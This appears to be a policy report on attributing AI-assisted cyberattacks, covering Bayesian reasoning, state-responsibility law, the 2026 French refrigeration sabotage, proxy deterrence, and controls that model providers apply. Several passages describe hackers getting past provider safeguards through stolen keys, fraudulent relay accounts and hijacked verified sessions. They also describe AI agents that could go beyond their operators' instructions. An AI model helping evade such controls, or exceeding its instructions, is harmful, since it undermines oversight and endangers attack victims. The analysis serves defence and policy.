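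Sharing tools and skills doesn't affect human sources, which often settle questions that technical evidence leaves open. The best evidence about i-Soon came from its own leaked files. In 2021 Lab Dookhtegan, a group that presents itself as Iranian dissidents, published a plan for a cyberattack on *Charlie Hebdo*. French agencies confirmed in November 2026 that an IRGC unit had targeted the newspaper.

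### Whether sophistication still tells analysts anything

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It argued that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between state services and individuals. Its examples were a hacktivist with stolen keys, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator. Each sustained a campaign against many victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

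Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such a change would matter. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that states run 20 per cent of all hacking operations, that 80 per cent of state operations look sophisticated, and that 8 per cent of the others do. Then:

P(state | sophisticated) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.224 ≈ 71%

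In a thousand operations, that is 160 sophisticated ones run by states and 64 run by others. Now suppose AI lets 60 per cent of the others look sophisticated:

P(state | sophisticated) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%

The states have not changed, but 480 other operations now look like theirs. An analyst who still assumes a state is behind every sophisticated attack will be wrong three times in four. Sophistication now raises the probability of state involvement only from 20 to 25 per cent. Even if AI improved the states too, and every state operation looked sophisticated, the probability would rise only to 29 per cent.

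Crude attacks also become less informative. The probability that an unsophisticated-looking operation is state-run is about 5 per cent under the first set of numbers and about 11 per cent under the second.

Other evidence can make up for the loss. Suppose that among the 640 sophisticated operations in the second case, analysts find a telling server overlap in half of the state operations and 5 per cent of the others. That leaves 80 state operations and 24 others, so a sophisticated operation with the overlap has a 77 per cent chance of being state-run. The calculation works only if the clues are independent. A hacker who plants Farsi comments can also work Iranian hours, in which case the second clue adds little evidence to the first.

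Nobody has measured the real percentages. Anthropic's selected cases show that individuals can now run operations of this kind, but not how many do. The half-working tools that Cisco Talos saw from novices suggest a smaller shift than the one in the example.

"Sophistication" also covers several abilities that AI affects differently. Models have made it easier to attack many victims quickly, write custom tools and understand unfamiliar systems, but they have not made it as easy to stay hidden. Anthropic found that the French speaker among the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had exposed the address of one of their own servers and the access codes for several of their Telegram bots. Restraint over months and the ability to use what was stolen may remain better signs of a state than technical polish. But secrecy is also getting easier to automate, since GTG-20006 had agents check whether its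 malware had been noticed.

Anthropic is more moderate in practice than its slogan, because it still treats methods as evidence when they fit a known group. For example, it described GTG-20006's methods and choice of targets as consistent with Russian state espionage. The slogan is most persuasive as a warning against inferring state involvement from an attack's general quality.

### Provider logs, private models and stolen keys

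Closed models can make attribution easier because the provider's logs contain details no victim could see, such as the language of the requests and occasionally the hacker's name. The provider can also connect attacks that share no server or malware if the same account was used for them. If a hacker relies on an AI agent throughout an operation, the provider may have a fuller record than investigators have ever had.

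Outsiders see only what the provider publishes, but governments that know which provider to ask can get more through cooperation or a court order.

Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware leave no usage records with an AI provider. Investigators can still seize the machine or find it exposed online, but otherwise they must rely on evidence from the victim's systems, and AI has weakened that evidence.

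A stolen key is worse than no record in one respect, because it points to the wrong person. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, a French speaker, used one victim's key to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity platform. Anyone who looked only at the account details would have blamed the key's owner. The content of the sessions was more helpful, because the affiliate also used stolen access to work on a shop for stolen payment cards, and somebody reading those requests could have connected them with the shop.

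The groups that most need deniability therefore gain the most from private models, if they can afford the hardware. A state could solve the hardware problem for a proxy by giving it a model or running one for it. Whether the state would then be responsible for the proxy's attacks is a legal question.

### When a state answers for a proxy

The general rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of the relevant ones as customary law. Article 4 makes a state responsible for its own organs, including its armed forces, and Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their orders. A state is therefore responsible for a military unit that poses as hacktivists, and nobody needs to show how closely the government supervised it.

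Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of people outside the government if they carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own, which takes more than expressing approval. In the classic example, the International Court of Justice found in 1980 that the militants who stormed the US embassy in Tehran had not at first acted for Iran, but that the Iranian government had made the occupation its own by endorsing it and deciding to keep the hostages. Article 11 will hardly ever apply to proxies, because states use them to preserve deniability.

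Most of the argument is over what "control" means in Article 8. The United States had financed, armed and trained the contra rebels, but in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the same court refused to hold it responsible for their abuses, because Nicaragua had not shown that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened.

The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower threshold in *Tadić* (1999). For an organised armed group, it required only "overall control", which means the state must finance or equip the group and also help coordinate or plan its general military activity. The state need not order each attack. The tribunal was trying an individual and needed the test mainly to decide whether the war in Bosnia counted as international.

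In its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, saying that it stretched the link between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility almost to breaking point. A claimant must show that the state gave instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which the violations occurred. The court therefore did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, although it found that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide.

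The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by international legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, applies these rules to hacking. It is influential but not legally binding. The manual adopts the effective control test. Under this test, a state has effective control when it determines how a specific operation is carried out, which includes being able to start the activities that make up the operation and to order a halt. General support and encouragement are not enough.

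For AI models, the tests come out roughly as follows.

| What the state does | Whether it answers for the group's attack |
|---|---|
| Lets a company publish weights that a group later uses | No |
| Gives a group a model, or an account, and leaves it to choose its victims | No under effective control; overall control would also require help with planning |
| Supplies the model, sets the target of a particular attack and can call it off | Probably, under Article 8 |
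| Has its own officers run the agent behind a hacktivist brand | Yes, under Article 4 |
| Praises the attack afterwards | No, unless it adopts the attack as its own |

Supplying a model is much like supplying weapons, and under the *Nicaragua* judgment a state is not responsible for every use of the weapons it supplies. Agents make it harder to tell supply from control. Suppose a state runs an agent on its own servers, writes its standing instructions and lets a volunteer use it to start an attack. The state shaped the attack and could have stopped it, which looks a good deal like effective control as the *Tallinn Manual* describes it. If the volunteer entered the target and the state only kept the servers running, the state's role looks more like lending equipment. The existing judgments concern armed men, so a court would have to decide how far a standing instruction to software counts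 as directing the person who uses it.

A state can also breach international law by supplying a group with the means to attack. In *Nicaragua* the court held that arming and training the contras was an unlawful use of force against Nicaragua, but that merely funding them was not a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual* reasons by analogy that giving an organised group malware, and the training to use it in cyberattacks on another state, could also be a use of force. The analogy is weak for a general-purpose model, since the group could download something similar. Supplying a model trained to attack a particular type of power station controller, along with instruction in using it, would be much closer to the malware case. The victim state would still have to prove the delivery, and a model passed on privately leaves little trace.

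### The French refrigeration attacks

France's accusation against Iran combined all these kinds of attribution on one day, 9 November 2026. CERT-FR published a technical report, and readers can also find the foreign ministry's declaration and the Paris prosecutor's press release through its *Activités cyber offensives ciblant la France menées par des acteurs iraniens* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026), the announcement came minutes after Reuters revealed that investigators privately suspected Iran.

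On the night of 11 October, the attackers changed the defrost settings of refrigeration equipment at about 700 sites. The victims included supermarkets, small butcher shops, a slaughterhouse and food factories. *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés*, published by the French government's public information service, Vie publique, puts the food losses at tens of millions of euros.

The technical case is in CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), which presents the IRGC as the sponsor and its unit Shahid Kaveh as the attacker. The agencies call their evidence a *faisceau d'indices*, a bundle of clues, and list four:

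- The servers behind the attack had also been looking for Schneider Electric industrial equipment in the same period, using techniques that Shahid Kaveh had used since at least April 2026.
- The attackers found their targets with a scanning tool that the unit habitually uses.
- CyberbanNews, an online outlet that the agencies connect with the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' servers.

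The prosecutor's office added that some internet addresses led to devices in Iran (Xinhua, *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos*, 2026).

Most of this evidence is weak on its own. Other hackers can use the same scanning tool, and anyone can plant Farsi text. The April 2026 technique relies on a standard protocol for communicating with industrial equipment. The press was already covering the attack by 13 October, so an outlet friendly to the IRGC had good reason to repeat the news.

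The shared servers are the best evidence of the four, because a forger would have had to run the earlier searches too, or take over somebody else's machines. In October 2019 British and American agencies reported a takeover of this kind, in which Turla, the same Russian group that France accused in July 2026, hijacked Iranian hackers' tools and servers to reach its own targets. Nobody has published any sign of a similar takeover in the French case.

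CERT-FR's account of the unit's history is more persuasive than some of the listed clues. The agency reports that Shahid Kaveh claimed a sabotage campaign that hit Israeli refrigeration equipment in March and April 2026. Few groups have any record of attacking such equipment, and this one had done so, or at least claimed to, six months earlier.

France probably also knows more than it published. It identified Reza Salarvand, whom nobody had publicly named before according to Martin, as a commander of the unit. The four technical clues can't explain how France got his name and photograph. Intelligence Online's *Comment Paris a attribué à Téhéran la cyberattaque sur ses supermarchés* (2026) says that secret exchanges at the top of the French state contributed to the decision. Microsoft had also privately tied Iran to the sabotage at least two weeks before the announcement, according to three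 people who spoke to Reuters. Microsoft sees different data from the French agencies, so its agreement would strongly support the attribution, but it declined to comment and outsiders do not know what it based its conclusion on.

The prosecutor's claim is narrower than the ministry's because it concerns individuals. The judicial investigation covers the head of Shahid Kaveh, two deputies and anyone else investigators identify, and a French court would need proof against each of them. The claim is also stronger, because the office said that the attack was "carried out to serve a foreign power", according to CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*. French criminal law punishes sabotage more severely when the saboteur acts in a foreign power's interest. In international law the case would be simple if the facts hold, because the IRGC is part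 of Iran's armed forces and Article 4 would apply. The unit's use of CyberAv3ngers and other hacktivist personas would make no legal difference.

DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) sets out the doubts most carefully. It points out that nobody outside the French government has verified the government's evidence. It calls the method "trivial" because the equipment was reachable from the internet and still had its original passwords and settings, so almost anybody who found it could have done the damage. Saher Naumaan of the security company Proofpoint similarly told Reuters that the sabotage showed less about Iran's skill than about "how exposed these systems are".

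On 4 November, two days after a second wave of attacks on refrigeration equipment across Europe, the pro-Russian groups NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance released a video making a rival claim of responsibility for the supermarket attacks. They named the makers of the equipment and described the method, but DomainTools notes that the press had already published those details. Both groups depend on publicity, so the video is poor evidence that they carried out the attacks.

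Romania's cybersecurity director called the attacks technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. Treating crude attacks as unlikely to come from a state is a reasonable rule of thumb, and in the invented example above they usually don't. But the rule works badly for Shahid Kaveh, which built its reputation on simple attacks against exposed industrial controllers. An analyst who expects states to use sophisticated methods will overlook those that don't need them.

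France accused Iran only of the October attacks. The November wave hit businesses in at least 11 countries, and CERT-FR's report does not cover it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, told Sabin that week that Russia was "a reasonable first suspect" because the attacks were concentrated in Europe. Recorded Future suspects the Iranian group it tracks, or an affiliate, of both waves, but has no technical evidence of its own linking them to either. The method was easy and the October attacks were widely reported, so a different group could have copied them. On the published evidence, Iran was likely responsible for the October attacks, but whether it was responsible for the November wave is an open question.

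Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusation on 10 November. According to Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026), it called the claims malicious and unfounded, and said France was trying to distract the public from its "destructive policies" towards Iran and the region. It also said Iran would take any measures it thought necessary against illegal foreign activities. Press TV's *Iran dismisses France’s ‘preposterous’ claims in fridge cyberattack incident* (2026), from Iranian state television, uses the phrase "baseless and one-sided". The published summaries include no response from the ministry about the servers, the Farsi or the internet addresses. Iran routinely issues denials, so this one changes the probability that it was involved very little.

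None of the four clues involves AI, and CERT-FR does not mention it. Sabin wrote in early November that no clear evidence linked the refrigeration attacks to AI or automation, and reported nothing firmer in December. The attackers also had little need for AI, because the equipment was so easy to break into. CERT-FR does report that since at least June 2024 Shahid Kaveh has had scripts for finding and controlling industrial equipment from three manufacturers. Neither CERT-FR nor OpenAI has said whether these include the scripts the group drafted with ChatGPT.

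## Deterring states that act through proxies

Iran denied the refrigeration attacks the day after France accused it. States that use proxies nearly always deny such accusations. Governments still make them, partly because they hope to deter the next attack. Deterrence means persuading someone not to attack by changing what they expect to happen if they do.

In deterrence by punishment, a government threatens consequences after an attack, such as sanctions, prosecution or a counterattack. In deterrence by denial, potential victims strengthen their defences until an attack seems so likely to fail that it isn't worth the effort. Unlike punishment, denial doesn't require knowing who is behind an attack.

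### The deterrence condition

The threat of punishment deters an attack when the attacker's expected cost exceeds its expected gain:

p × C > G

Here p is the chance that the victim blames the right attacker and acts on it, C is the penalty, and G is the expected gain. Justin Canfil's *Honing Cyber Attribution* makes the same point from the attacker's side, observing that cyberattacks are worthwhile when they do the most damage at the least risk.

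As an invented example, suppose an attack is worth 10 to a government and the penalty is 40. If the chance of being blamed is 50 per cent, the expected penalty is 20, so the government holds back. If the chance falls to 20 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 8 and the attack becomes worthwhile. A penalty of 40 no longer deters the attack once the chance drops below 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, the victim could deter it only by raising the penalty above 50 or cutting the gain below 8.

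Shared AI models probably lower p, because they make code, language and skill weaker evidence of who carried out an attack, though nobody has measured by how much. But p also depends on whether the victim acts once it has identified the attacker. If a victim identifies the culprit half the time and acts on half of those findings, p is 25 per cent and the expected cost is 10, which equals the gain. A government that improves its forensics but rarely acts on the results gets little deterrence from them.

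The condition treats each attacker separately, but Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a defender who faces several potential attackers and has only imperfect evidence of who did what. The defender can miss an attack, see one that never happened or blame the wrong party. In 1998, for example, the Pentagon first attributed break-ins at military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

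In this model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others run a smaller risk and attack more too. Whoever carried out the second wave of refrigeration attacks, in November 2026, could benefit from suspicion of others. Some suspected Russia, and, as Sabin reports, the security company SentinelOne noted that Russian-aligned hackers had previously claimed attacks on European refrigeration systems. Iran was also a plausible suspect because it had just been accused of the October wave, and American investigators reportedly suspected it of tampering with freezers on US military bases that summer.

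Baliga and colleagues also found that better attribution can weaken deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, but greater certainty about who attacked does not always do so. A government that would have retaliated on fairly good evidence may look further, become less sure in some cases and then do nothing. They advise committing in advance to a policy of retaliation and being toughest on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, which are not always the most aggressive. An adversary is easier to deter if its attacks are easy to trace or if it has more to lose from retaliation. By that standard, threats are less useful against a state whose proxies run their own AI models, and the case for investing in defence is stronger.

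### Whether deniability pays

Scholars disagree about how much a state gains by using proxies it can disown. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016) describes two dangers for the sponsor. One is a "Promethean dilemma", in which a government equips a group with tools that the group may later turn against it. The other is unintended escalation, in which a group with bolder political aims than its sponsor's exceeds its instructions and starts a crisis the sponsor didn't want.

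In *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022), Canfil went further and argued that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer benefit the states that sponsor it. Denial protects a sponsor only if the victim wants proof of the sponsor's orders before responding. International courts require something like that proof, but a minister can expel diplomats without it.

Several researchers have since tested how people react to deniable attacks. Williamson (2024), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, asked Americans about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. When a proxy carried out the attack, respondents blamed the foreign government modestly less and were less supportive of sanctions on its senior leaders. Their support for more forceful responses did not change.

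Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, tested denials that are plainly false. Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked US commercial ships in the Persian Gulf, and all of them saw evidence of who was responsible. Some then read that the attacker had admitted the attack, and others that it had denied it. The denial reduced support for escalation. Some people doubted the evidence, while others thought their country's reputation was less at stake, since an attacker who denies an attack is not openly daring the victim to respond. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between the effects of a Russian denial and a Russian admission.

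Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, ran experiments on cadets at the US Military Academy that tested both proxies and cyberattacks. The cadets were more likely to want to escalate after a deniable attack than after an undeniable one, but the responses they chose were milder. Both results can hold because escalation means responding more intensely than the attacker did. On a ten-step scale of intensity, answering a step 1 attack at step 2 is escalation, while answering a step 9 attack at step 8 is not, even though the step 8 response is far harsher.

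The experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different things. Williamson compared proxies with state forces, Bloch and McManus compared denial with admission, and Sukin and Hedgecock looked at both whether a response escalated and how harsh it was. Together they suggest that deniability often makes retaliation milder but does not prevent it. Milder retaliation means a smaller penalty in the deterrence condition. If a denial cuts the invented penalty from 40 to 16, the expected penalty at a 50 per cent chance of blame is 8, the same as when the chance of blame fell to 20 per cent. A sponsor can therefore benefit from a denial even if hardly anyone believes it.

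These were Americans responding to fictional attacks. Real governments may be more cautious than the cadets because they also have to consider allies, trade and the risk of war. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research by Abramson and Baram, who found that states tend to look for ways to save face after a cyberattack, even when they are confident about who did it.

### Employers, agents and cheap AI

In economic terms, the relationship between a state and its proxy is that of an employer and an agent. The employer wants a job done but cannot see everything the agent does, and the agent has aims of its own. An ordinary firm tries to close that gap, but Sukin and Hedgecock explain that it gives a state deniability.

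The state still needs some means of restraining the group, such as withholding money, tools, information about targets or protection from arrest. Protection matters most in Russia, where, according to the Atlantic Council, some groups receive orders and money while others are free to operate as long as they do not upset the government. Russia quickly withdrew and then restored this protection for the REvil ransomware gang. President Biden raised the gang's attacks with President Putin at a summit in Geneva in June 2021, and the FSB later arrested more than a dozen members. OCCRP's *Criminal Proxies Offer ‘Perfect Cover’ for Russian Cyber Offensive* reports that REvil was active again by April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that Russian authorities declined to press charges over its American victims.

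Nobody seems to have tested how AI changes this relationship, so what follows is inference from cases that researchers collected for other reasons.

Cheap AI could make groups harder to restrain, because they need less from a patron. The lone hacktivist who attacked European parties with stolen API keys had no state tools or money, and the hacker in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with very modest skills. Threatening to withhold tools won't restrain a group that can get them elsewhere. This increases the danger of unintended escalation that Borghard and Lonergan describe, since a volunteer group could attack something far more important than its patron had in mind. Their Promethean dilemma may become less serious, because a patron adds little to the danger by handing over tools that are already easy to find.

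AI does not replace a state's protection from arrest, however. A gang in Moscow with the best model available still depends on the police leaving it alone. A state will therefore probably lose the least control over gangs it merely tolerates, because it never equipped them, and the most over volunteers it supplies but cannot arrest because they live abroad.

AI could also make states less dependent on proxy groups. Artex, the AI-powered tool that Vapor Panda used in its 11-day campaign, does work that once required skilled people. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Sabin that it probed websites for weaknesses far faster than a person could. An intelligence service with such tools needs fewer contractors, and a few of its officers could pose as a hacktivist group with hundreds of members.

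States that used proxies for their labour should need them less once their own services can do the work. But a service that does the work itself has no separate group to blame, so states that used proxies for deniability should still want them, perhaps only as names on a Telegram channel. Russia's military intelligence service, which already had excellent hackers, used proxies mostly for deniability.

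Replacing human proxies with AI agents does not solve a state's problem of control, because agents can also go beyond their instructions. In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that operators could lose control of agents that match sophisticated criminal groups at hacking, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. In the July tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations, so the risk is more than theoretical. A government accused of an attack could also blame the software, much as it now blames patriotic volunteers.

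A state's control over its proxies probably weakens most where it was already loose. A state that runs the model for its proxies could keep logs and switch the model off, which would give it more control than it ever had over volunteers. Running the model would also create better evidence of the state's involvement.

### What punishment has achieved

Governments have punished both proxies and the officials behind them, mostly since 2014, when the United States began indicting hackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The fullest assessment of these measures is a study of Russia for the London think tank Chatham House, *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026). It concludes that the measures have disrupted particular groups but have not weakened the wider network of groups and suppliers.

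Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so a foreign indictment seldom leads to a trial while the accused stays in Russia. Amin Stigal, a Russian whom the United States charged in 2024 with helping Russian military intelligence attack Ukrainian government systems, was still at large in March 2026. Ukraine has tried people in their absence, including two members of an FSB-backed group whom a Ukrainian court sentenced in October 2024 over more than 5,000 attacks.

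Indictments make it dangerous for the accused to travel. South Korea and Italy arrested and extradited Russians associated with the Phobos ransomware, and the United States had Victoria Dubranova extradited over her alleged work for CARR and NoName057(16). Her cases were still in progress in late March 2026. Her arrest might deter volunteers who want to travel abroad, but it is unlikely to deter Russian generals.

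Sanctions freeze assets, ban travel and prohibit financial transactions. They can also make it illegal to supply services, including AI services, to the people or organisations listed. The EU sanctioned six people over cyberattacks in June 2024, and Britain sanctioned 18 Russian military intelligence officers and three units in July 2025. Hakmeh and colleagues think the main value of sanctions may be to show that allies are united, because many of those listed own little in the West. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, which slows them down.

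Mild penalties may even weaken deterrence. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, giving a defender a new, less destructive way to retaliate can sometimes have this effect, whereas adding a more destructive one always helps. If sanctions on individuals are now such an option, ministers may choose them where they would once have responded more harshly, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

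Rewards for information are meant to persuade a group's members or acquaintances to inform on it. Their effect is hard to see because successful informants stay secret. The State Department's September 2026 reward for information on Amir Yaryab did not prevent CyberAv3ngers' alleged attack on French refrigerators a month later, though it may still produce information.

Takedowns, in which police seize servers and web addresses, have the clearest results. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in 2024, targets services that many criminals share, such as malware that installs other malware. Uren collected figures on how long several of these services took to return.

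| Target | Action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, a ransomware gang | Police seized servers and exposed internal data in February 2024 | New website within days, but activity fell sharply |
| Bumblebee, malware that installs other malware | Endgame disrupted it in May 2024 | Back by October 2024 |
| SystemBC, malware that hides attackers' traffic | Endgame disrupted it | Back within three months |
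| DanaBot, malware that steals data | Endgame disrupted it | Back within six months |
| NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacktivist group | Police disrupted more than 100 servers in July 2025 | New claims of attacks within days |

A gang can return after a police operation without recovering. LockBit rebuilt its website, but the criminals who had rented its ransomware no longer trusted it. Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that the operation deterred the activity without eliminating the gang. Uren also points out that police have carried out second operations, as they did in May 2025 against Bumblebee and Trickbot. In June 2026 they took down 106 servers and domains belonging to SocGholish, which spreads malware through fake software updates, and Dutch police cleaned 14,971 infected websites.

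Shared services are good targets because one takedown disrupts many groups. But most of Operation Endgame's targets are criminal businesses with no published state tie, and volunteers who launch simple DDoS attacks need little that police can seize. During the July 2025 operation, the authorities warned NoName057(16) volunteers that they could face prosecution. The authorities believed that some of the less committed volunteers stopped, but had no reliable count. AI may also help groups recover faster from takedowns, since agents that can rebuild detected malware could presumably help to rebuild a service, though nobody has measured this.

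Hakmeh and colleagues found no public evidence that indictments, sanctions and takedowns together had reduced Russia's reliance on proxies. Punishment may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how much Russia would have used proxies without it. But the penalties fall mostly on the proxies, and Sukin and Hedgecock observe that retaliating against a proxy does minimal harm to its sponsor. Such penalties can still make recruits harder to find. Hakmeh and colleagues recommend that allies concentrate on the hosting companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and suppliers that many proxies share, and prepare sanctions before the next attack.

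### The UN norm and the duty to act

States have agreed on paper that they should not use proxies in this way. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN endorsed 11 norms of responsible behaviour online. Their report states that governments "must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts" with information technology. The wording is weaker for groups that a state merely tolerates. Governments "should seek to ensure" that these groups do not use their territory to commit such acts.

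Another norm is that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyberattacks from their territory. The underlying idea, which lawyers call due diligence, goes back to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships.

Due diligence could be the best legal answer to proxies. A victim would have to prove only that a state knew about the attacks and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them, not that it controlled the group. This would reach governments at Healey's step 3, which know about an attack and refuse to act. AI would also be less of an obstacle, because it wouldn't matter whether a gang's skill came from a state, a model or its own members. But investigators would still have to locate the attackers, and AI agents can run on rented servers anywhere.

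The UN norms are not binding, and governments disagree about whether a binding duty exists alongside them. Most states that have published a position say it does, as do the EU and the African Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not regard the duty as customary international law. France and Switzerland say that a breach would entitle the victim to take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty applies only when a government knows of an attack or also when it should have known, and whether the government must prevent attacks or only stop them once they begin.

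Four of the five governments in the Five Eyes alliance reject the rule that would most directly cover the gangs Russia tolerates. They may be reluctant to accept responsibility for everything that hackers do from servers on their territory. A permanent UN forum on these questions, the Global Mechanism, began work in March 2026, but Hakmeh and colleagues expect it to make little progress on proxies. Russia's agreement to the UN's norms has done little to change how it treats ransomware gangs.

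### Making attacks fail

Defence does not depend on Russia's cooperation or on knowing who the attacker is. In the invented example, a government faced an expected penalty of 8 for an attack worth 10. If better defences stop half of such attacks, the expected gain falls to 5, which is less than the penalty, so the same weak threat is enough to deter the government.

Russia and its proxies have attacked Ukrainian networks relentlessly since 2022, but Ukraine's government and armed forces have kept functioning. Hakmeh and colleagues credit extensive Western help and the better defences Ukraine has built up since 2014. This is some evidence that defence limits the damage from attacks, but not that it deters them, because Russia kept attacking.

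On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies called on business leaders to prepare for attacks by more capable AI, which they expected within months. Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) lists five practical actions:

1. Disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable from outside.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
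4. Limit who has access, and check identities properly.
5. Rehearse the response to a break-in before one happens.

The agencies acknowledge that none of this advice is new, but it is still good because an attacker using an AI tool needs a weakness to exploit. The refrigeration equipment in the French attacks was reachable from the internet and often still had its original passwords, so the first and fourth actions could have protected many of the shops even if no one had identified the attackers.

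Small organisations will find the advice harder to follow. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies include small and medium businesses among their intended readers, but they address boards and executives and urge them to give "cyber leaders" authority and resources. A butcher's shop has no board or cyber leader, and its owner may not know that the refrigerator is online or be able to afford to replace old equipment. Faster updates are also difficult when an outside contractor looks after the machines. According to Sabin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that AI could leave organisations with weak defences and outdated technology especially exposed.

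Stronger defences at large companies may also push attackers towards small ones. A spy who wants a particular ministry's files cannot simply switch targets, but a hacktivist front that wants publicity can attack whichever shops are easiest to break into. To deter such attacks, defenders have to protect a large share of the possible targets, not just the important ones. Manufacturers can do this more cheaply than shopkeepers by selling equipment that will not run on its original password and stays off the internet unless someone chooses to connect it. The agencies want secure default settings to become standard, but their statement does not require manufacturers to provide them, and equipment already in the shops will keep its current settings until someone changes them.

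## Controls that model providers can apply

Every request to a closed model passes through its provider's service, so the provider can make attacks harder before the targets have to defend themselves. It can check who signs up, where they are, what they ask for and how they use their accounts over time. Hackers who run open-weight models on their own machines avoid all of these controls.

### Identity and payment checks

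Many hostile accounts have got through sign-up with a temporary email address and a stolen card, or on a free trial that required no card. Anthropic now asks some users to verify their identity. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, runs the checks.

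Most users never face a check. Anthropic asks for one before granting certain capabilities, and says its systems can also trigger one when an account seems to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

Checks that match a person's face to an identity document should work best against bulk sign-ups, since a relay with 5,000 accounts would need thousands of documents and matching faces. They could also make bans last longer if the provider keeps a record of whose documents it has checked.

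Identity checks do little about people who really are who they claim to be. The helpers whom North Korea's IT schemes seem to have hired could have shown their own documents, and a firm like Chosun Expo, which sold software to ordinary customers, could have supplied a registration number. A selfie doesn't show who pays the applicant. Criminals also bypass the checks. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020, the gang that went after AI companies, hijacked victims' sessions on other services after the victims had verified their identities with their own documents.

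Nobody has published a count of the hostile accounts that identity checks have stopped. Anthropic was still finding thousands of fraudulent accounts in the summer of 2026, so many were getting through sign-up, but the company does not say how many had faced an identity check.

### Limits by country and ownership

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit business customers to its list of supported countries and forbid them to give access to anyone under US sanctions. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't use Claude, even if all its staff are Singaporean.

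Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies. According to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, it also complained that excluded groups were gaining access through subsidiaries abroad. A lawyer quoted in the article called the rule barring Chinese-owned entities the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

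The ownership rule blocks direct access by large companies, but it misses hacktivist channels, which have no shareholders, and a foreign parent with a 49 per cent stake falls below its threshold. Location checks have an even simpler weakness, which is that users can appear to be in another country. Most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot's relay network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

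The ownership rule does little to stop a determined user. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, long after the rule took effect, to Alibaba, one of the companies the Financial Times expected it to affect. The rule did let Anthropic ban the accounts without first showing that any particular request was harmful. People who obey the rule, such as the subsidiary's staff in Singapore, lose access entirely.

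### Refusals and classifiers

Refusals and classifiers apply whoever is asking, so they still work when a hacker has a false identity or a stolen key.

Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is in the same class of models as Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. When a request to Fable 5 touches on cybersecurity or certain other subjects, the safeguards pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to CSO, a security trade publication, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

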